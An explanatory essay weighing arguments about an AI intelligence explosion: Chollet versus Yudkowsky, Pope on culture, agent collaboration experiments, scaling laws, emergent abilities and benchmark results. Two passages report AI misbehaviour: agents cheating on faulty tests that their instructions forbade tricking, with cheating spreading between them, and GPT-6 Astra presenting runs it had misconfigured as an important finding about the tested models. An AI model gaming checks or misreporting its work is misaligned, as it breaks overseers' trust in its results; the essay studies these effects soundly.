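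François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, responded to a different claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion": that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AI soon left humans far behind. Chollet replied that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Without them, he wrote, humans are "just bipedal apes", a line quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He thought no individual person could build an AI more capable than a person, and no individual AI would build one more capable than itself, but civilization as a whole would gradually build such AIs.

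Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He pointed out that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which started with no record of human games and surpassed centuries of human skill at Go after three days of playing itself. His third example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who beat thousands of people coordinating their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine badly because speech carries so little information between them.

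Neither Go nor chess settles the question. A Go program gets the result of each game immediately and for free, while a scientist may wait years for the result of an experiment. Kasparov had studied generations of other people's games, so he also had the benefit of culture. But Chollet's argument is incomplete too, because even if individuals depend on civilization for nearly everything, an AI with access to the same civilization might add to it much faster than any person can.

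Pope argues against the idea that an AI's own learning might suddenly outpace its training, as human learning outpaced evolution. He thinks this happened to humans for a reason that does not apply to AI. Before culture, what an animal learned died with it. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second. That is about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in which evolution takes one step. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learned survived them, and each adjustment was worth as much as one step of evolution, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

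According to Pope, AI developers waste far less than that. They train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9), so saving everything they learned would have helped little.

As *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes, Pope argues that human history supports nobody's forecast of AI progress, and he does not use it to predict smooth progress himself. He still thinks AI could improve very fast if AI systems speed up AI research, or if they seek out training data that gives them new skills. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did.

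Pope's calculation also overstates how much learning was lost before humans, because chimpanzees already learn skills such as nut-cracking from one another. But human culture kept growing and theirs did not. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) attributes this to symbolic language, which it calls a "zero-to-one difference" between having no way to represent complex ideas and having one that people can keep developing. If that is right, an AI that has learned a human language already has this way of representing complex ideas.

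### How much of the gain is left?

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued both sides of this question. He conceded that we cannot credit better brains with anything we credit to large populations or to writing, but he argued that better brains still mattered because culture needs them. Even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, he thought, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. A critic can accept that better brains made speech and writing possible, and still argue that speech and writing then multiplied what brains could do, and that this multiplication will not happen again unless another invention of that kind exists.

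But humans could be only 1% of the way, not 99%, from the beginnings of culture to sharing knowledge as well as possible. They pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it in the process, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills to one another, or run as thousands of copies of an Einstein who share their thoughts. The critic's best answer is that the first 1% may have brought more benefit than all the rest would.

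A simple formula shows how that could be. Suppose each of *N* people does one unit of thinking and can also draw on a share *c* of what everyone else has done. Each then has

1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

units to work with. In a population of 100 million, that is 1 unit if nobody shares anything, about a million if *c* is 1%, and about 99 million if it is 99%. A thousand people who share 1% have 11 units each, and outdo 100 million who share nothing. Yet a thousand people who share everything have only 1,000 units each, far fewer than 100 million who share 1%. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in words.

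He objects that a pile of uranium would behave differently, because impurities absorb neutrons and each lost neutron matters. Losses can matter for knowledge too. If each generation adds one unit and keeps only a share *c* of what it inherited, the stock levels off at 1/(1 − *c*).

| Share passed on | Units each person has, if 100 million people pool their work | Units that build up, if each generation keeps this share |
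|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | About 1 million | 1.01 |
| 99% | About 99 million | 100 |

The first 1% of sharing brings a millionfold gain when people pool their work, but almost nothing when they pass it down the generations, where nearly all the gain comes later. So the critic's answer depends on which kind of sharing made the difference for humans. Either way, going from 1% to 99% multiplies the stock by about 99. That is much less than a millionfold gain, but it could still matter a great deal, even if 99 times as much thinking does not make anyone 99 times as capable.

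Yudkowsky also asks why printing, and later the Industrial Revolution, seem to have brought greater returns than speech or writing if the main gain had already been made. This is weaker evidence, since the Industrial Revolution began some three centuries after Gutenberg's press and had many other causes.

Yudkowsky says that in a sense every gain happens once, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He readily believes that hominins crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past one, and he is extremely sceptical that none remain. This is a good answer to the claim that no further gain as large as culture is possible. It is a weaker answer to the narrower claim that human history is no evidence of another one, and Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute either view.

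### Can a human-level mind understand anything?

Humans can also grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number 37. Some people suspect that no mind can be more general than a human one. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a theorem establishes that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so the novel's future has very fast minds but no superintelligent ones.

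Computer science seems to support the idea. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow such a machine's rules, and so could in principle do the same.

But carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who cannot learn linear algebra but is immortal and never bored. This person could simulate by hand a computer that was simulating the mathematician John von Neumann. Correct statements about linear algebra would appear on the paper, but the person writing them would know only which symbol to write next. If the person and the paper together understand linear algebra, that understanding comes from the program, which somebody else had to supply. The work would also be very slow, since a billion steps at one step a second take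 about 32 years, compared with about a second on a modern processor. An immortal mouse would also meet the standard of being able to carry out the computation, so that standard cannot distinguish one kind of mind from another.

Chollet denied that any intelligence is general. An octopus's is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human, and a theorem shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answered that the real world is not a random mixture of all possible problems, and that some methods work in more of it than others. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

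(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

This rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. But if the sequence heads, tails, tails repeats four times, the rule puts the chance of heads next at 5/14, or 36%. A person sees the pattern and confidently expects heads. Another mind could be more general than a person in the same way, and Yudkowsky suggests one that could rewrite its own code to represent each new problem well.

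People can apparently understand every future technology they can imagine. This does not show that greater powers of abstraction would have little use, because people would be unable to list the technologies that were beyond them.

### Could AI have a cultural gain of its own?

According to a summary in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in being able to save knowledge that death used to destroy. His view suggests looking for something else that is now continually lost but could start to accumulate. For AI, an obvious candidate is what an agent (here, a language model that carries out a task over many steps) works out during a task. Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it, so the agent's discoveries are lost when the task ends unless it writes them down or someone trains a model on them.

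AI systems can also share knowledge in ways that people cannot. A child needs years to learn what its parents know, but copying a network's parameters copies everything it has learned. Still, a thousand identical copies know no more than one. They benefit from each other only if they learn different things and then exchange them, and in the past two years researchers have begun to test whether they do.

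*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where agents work on open mathematical problems. Each agent can see the others' best solutions, discuss them and check its own solutions with a public program. In about two months, agents set new records on 11 problems. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles in a plane, the answer is six. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 with slight overlaps. Another found a much better way to shrink the overlaps, noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were nearly whole, and rounded them to get an exact solution. The researchers then had agents extend the method to reach 604.

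This is cumulative work in the ordinary sense, since the second agent started from what the first had left. The records alone do not show how well the same agents would have done in isolation. Nobody knows how much the agents' owners helped, because the owners can stay anonymous.

In *Athanor* (2026), four agents tried to improve a language model by further training. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but wrote no notes for their teammates and took none of their checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's parameters. They could have shared from the start, but did so only after the operator told them that the team's result would count. After one agent first used a new training method, the other three adopted it within six hours. Of the 32 checkpoints they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four. People have no equivalent, because a student cannot start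 from a copy of the teacher's brain. *Agora* (2026) presents a system meant to make sharing among agents routine, with a common record of methods, results and failed attempts that later agents can check and extend.

Small models can also partly make up for their size by sharing what they learn. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had models with 1 to 4 billion parameters solve mathematical problems, check one another's answers, store the ones that passed and train on them. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points and came closer to those of models with more than 70 billion parameters. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that peer checking contributed most.

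### What agents lose and what they spread

The most careful measurement of what agents pass on, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), is less encouraging. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds in a world and remembered everything. For comparison, eight agents played one round each in turn, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space, since a note of that length written by a designer let even the weakest model succeed almost every time.

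All six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did from its own history, losing between 19% and 48% of the gain. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. Facts already in the notes usually carried over. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules took several lives to work out, and no agent in the chain had more than one life and a summary to work from.

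Changing agents was not the problem. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, agents had the following scores out of 5 in the later lives.

| What each new life starts with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as an agent that had lived through it. The agents met a new layout in every life, so a successor could not succeed just by repeating a route. The result supports the idea that AI could accumulate knowledge in a way people cannot, since no apprentice can take in everything a master has seen and done. But the record covered only a few short games, and years of work would be much harder to pass on whole. In an earlier experiment with people, chains of players who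 left each other messages learned about as fast as individuals, though Liu cautions that the tasks differed.

Agents can also fail to use what the group already knows. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of 16 agents kept avoiding a resource after it had recovered, and missed deadlines as a result. They did better when told in their instructions that a resource might recover. In the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents extended each other's creations and built up institutions when shared artifacts, limits on their thinking and pressure to survive reinforced one another. Without that combination, the societies collapsed or stopped accumulating culture. These results seem to fit Hanson's view that culture needs enough support better than the view that it follows automatically once agents can use language.

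Bad habits can spread as easily as good methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that code could pass only by tricking it, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But models differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

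The mathematical agents had a reliable check on every solution, so copying solutions that had passed was a good policy. The same policy spread cheating among Vaid's agents because their check was unreliable. Much of what people want AI to discover has no quick and reliable test, which may limit how far agents can safely build on each other's work.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The habit also carried over poorly through written notes. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only their notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

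## What scaling AI systems has shown

Researchers have only begun to study what groups of AI agents can build up together, but they have measured the effects of enlarging a single network for years. Those measurements are direct evidence about whether scaling can give a system new abilities, regardless of what happened in ape evolution.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers score the predictions. After "I really like", a model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The score for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, here 1.39. The average score over many tokens is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

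In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as the computation used in training grows, following a power law much like the one Gwern uses for GPT-3. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws.

Size was never the only quantity in these laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

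loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train, but had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only about match Chinchilla's loss, according to the formula.

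Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but it is hard to tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models at about 0.76 were producing one new result after another on open mathematical problems. Between those two losses, the probability a model typically gave to what actually came next rose only from 37% to 47%. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

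### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do not improve smoothly with scale. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, and accuracy then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If they were right, scaling had produced threshold effects like those some people see in human evolution.

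Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often results from how performance is measured. The tests usually gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Smoother measures, such as the probability of each correct token, improved steadily and predictably on the same tasks, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is correct with probability *p*¹⁰.

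| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model can go from usually failing a ten-step problem to usually solving it without anything new appearing inside the network, if its chance of getting each step right rises from 0.90 to 0.99. On a hundred-step problem, the same improvement takes it from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time.

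The jump still matters when someone needs the whole answer, because one wrong step makes a calculation wrong. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues shows only that a jump in a test score is poor evidence of a new mechanism. The same caution applies to animals. An ape that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish a ten-step task on about 3% of its attempts, and a researcher who counts only finished tasks may conclude that it lacks the ability.

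*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps, because researchers have also found sharp changes with continuous measures.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines public language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten networks of each size that differed in their random starting values. In one task, the network saw a series of numerals ending in 9, then the same series up to 8, and had to continue it. During training, the probability that each network gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the network and the next.

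The jump came when the network learned which earlier tokens to draw on, a process called attention. When the researchers put the attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy of the network from just before it, they recovered most of the new ability. So the jump was a real change in how the network worked, not a product of how it was measured.

But the ability did not appear at one particular size. Some of the smaller networks never learned the task, while all ten networks with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger networks also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between networks of the same size. Scaling made a sudden change more likely and made it happen earlier, but an average over many networks would have shown a gradual improvement.

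Sudden changes of this kind are compatible with smooth scaling laws. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If it learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its overall loss will fall smoothly. The skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied were very simple, and their networks were tiny by current standards. Their experiment supports the idea that scaling can produce new mechanisms, but not that many abilities arrive together once a network reaches a certain size.

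### Size and the other causes of progress

When developers release a larger model, they have usually also found better text to train on and more efficient training methods. After the network has learned to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass a check. Since 2024 they have also had models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computation on each question.

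Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) released figures that help separate these causes. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the losses of several models and their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests.

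| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length, predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4o, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger network, predicted text better than all three but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after the prediction stage.

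*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

The faster fall need not mean much larger training runs. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable available. That is still up to about 300 times as many operations as GPT-3's training used, so scale may still have been important. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments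 and for generating training data as well as for the final training run.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the shares from public data. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one ability score for each model, and assumed that

ability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that the company Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

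The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data would account for a little over half. But this estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 a year for the contribution of methods and data, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total. Kaplan's statement fits the upper part of that range, and he could draw on Anthropic's internal records.

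Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms is also difficult in principle, because many new methods help large networks more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is worth a 1.1-fold increase in computation in a small training run and a fourfold increase in a run 100,000 times larger. Most of the design's benefit would then depend on both the design and the scale. Yudkowsky similarly argued that larger brains and better algorithms made each other more useful.

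These findings count against the claim that enlarging one capacity is enough, at least for artificial networks. A defender might reply that predicting text is the basic capacity and everything else brings it out. Pachocki similarly writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from prediction. But o3 outscored GPT-4.5 even though o3's underlying network was worse at predicting text, so how a model uses its capacity can matter more than a moderate difference in how much it has.

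Part of Cantlon and Piantadosi's view fits the evidence. Developers made these gains with general methods that improved many abilities together, not by building in separate parts for grammar, analogy and mathematics. In Ho and colleagues' data, one number per model predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. A general capacity would produce this pattern, but so would companies working on every ability at once.

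Reasoning models also test whether a new idea can make AI progress abrupt. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of blog posts, suggests that Anthropic's models sped up by the same amount separately in late 2025, when the company adopted such methods on a large scale. On this evidence, one of the most important recent ideas in AI roughly doubled the rate of progress but did not cause a sudden leap. That favours Christiano over those who expect AI to rise as suddenly as humans did, though one case cannot rule out a larger jump from another idea.

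Whether AI ability has "doubled" depends on the scale used. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has the equal steps of a thermometer. A gain of ten points may be a much larger improvement at one end of an index than at the other.

### Tests of abilities once thought uniquely human

In 2023 Keith Holyoak, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, worked with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu to test GPT-3 on analogies. In one kind of problem, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on most problems. It did badly when it had to work out how to move sweets from one bowl to another with household objects, and some of the methods it proposed made no physical sense.

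Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell showed in 2024 that these successes were fragile. They gave people and GPT models the same kind of letter problem with a shuffled alphabet, so that the letter after "a" might be "m". People still did well, but the models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models were bad at counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and found that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run a program to count.

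Newer models have made this exchange largely outdated. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, which Chollet helped to design, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

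ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and aim the player has to discover. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% by November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Both GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from the same network, so about 30 points depended on the software around it.

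These puzzles differ from the tests that Penn and colleagues proposed for animals, but both require finding a structure in some examples and applying it to something that looks different. Models can now do this very well. But as with language-trained apes, a high score may partly reflect practice, because companies know about such tests and can train models on similar problems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks.

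The last column of the table of ten-step problems shows one way this could happen. If a model's failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the tasks it can complete half the time become ten times as long. Real tasks are more complicated, since a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Still, greater reliability can make the time horizon grow rapidly even if models gain no new kinds of ability.

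The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training text comes from mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude's training text did not contain this proof. But Claude learned mathematics from human writing, as human mathematicians do, and people also worked on the proof, so the result does not show what a larger network would discover by itself.

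Models do much less well at ordinary research work. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the work as it would grade an employee's. In the first results, from October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

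Newer models had similar weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

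Models can do advanced mathematics yet fail to notice that an experiment has failed for a trivial reason. These abilities usually go together in people, so someone who had seen only the models' mathematics might have expected them to find the office work easy.

### How networks differ from brains

The nearest counterpart of a parameter in the brain is a synapse, a connection between two neurons, and even that comparison is loose because a synapse changes its behaviour from moment to moment. GPT-3 has about twice as many parameters as a human brain has neurons, but less than a five-hundredth as many as it has synapses, using a common estimate of 100 trillion. The threefold difference in size between ape and human brains therefore can't be converted into a number of parameters. This doesn't refute the argument from size, but nobody can use that argument to say how much larger a network must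 become, or whether networks passed the relevant point years ago.

Networks also learn from human text, so a larger model that handles analogy may have learned this from its data, as BERT learned grammar. That is a serious problem for using networks as evidence about human evolution, as Cantlon and Piantadosi do. It matters less for forecasting AI, because developers have the text, and reinforcement learning can improve a model further where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics.

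Networks also need far more data than people do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words before the teenage years, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Enlarging networks has not yet given them the human brain's ability to learn so much from so little. This weakens the premise that networks resemble brains in whatever made brain enlargement work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to networks, because a child also learns by seeing and touching things and is born with a brain that evolution has shaped. A trained model can also pick up a new rule from three or four examples, as the ARC results show. Developers may not need networks to learn as efficiently as children if they can keep finding or generating enough data, but human evolution took a different route.

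Finally, an ape is worse than an adult human at almost every mental task, so it makes sense to speak of one gap between them, but there is no single gap between current models and people. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that even two leading models can rank differently depending on the subject. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

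This makes it unlikely that AI will pass the human level in everything at once, although the argument from speed might suggest that it would. AI's effects on particular jobs could still be sudden. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that a person has to check and repair work that meets only 65% of the requirements. Once a model reliably meets all of them, people can hand over the whole task. Epoch has already handed over one task, making basic charts, and removed it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.
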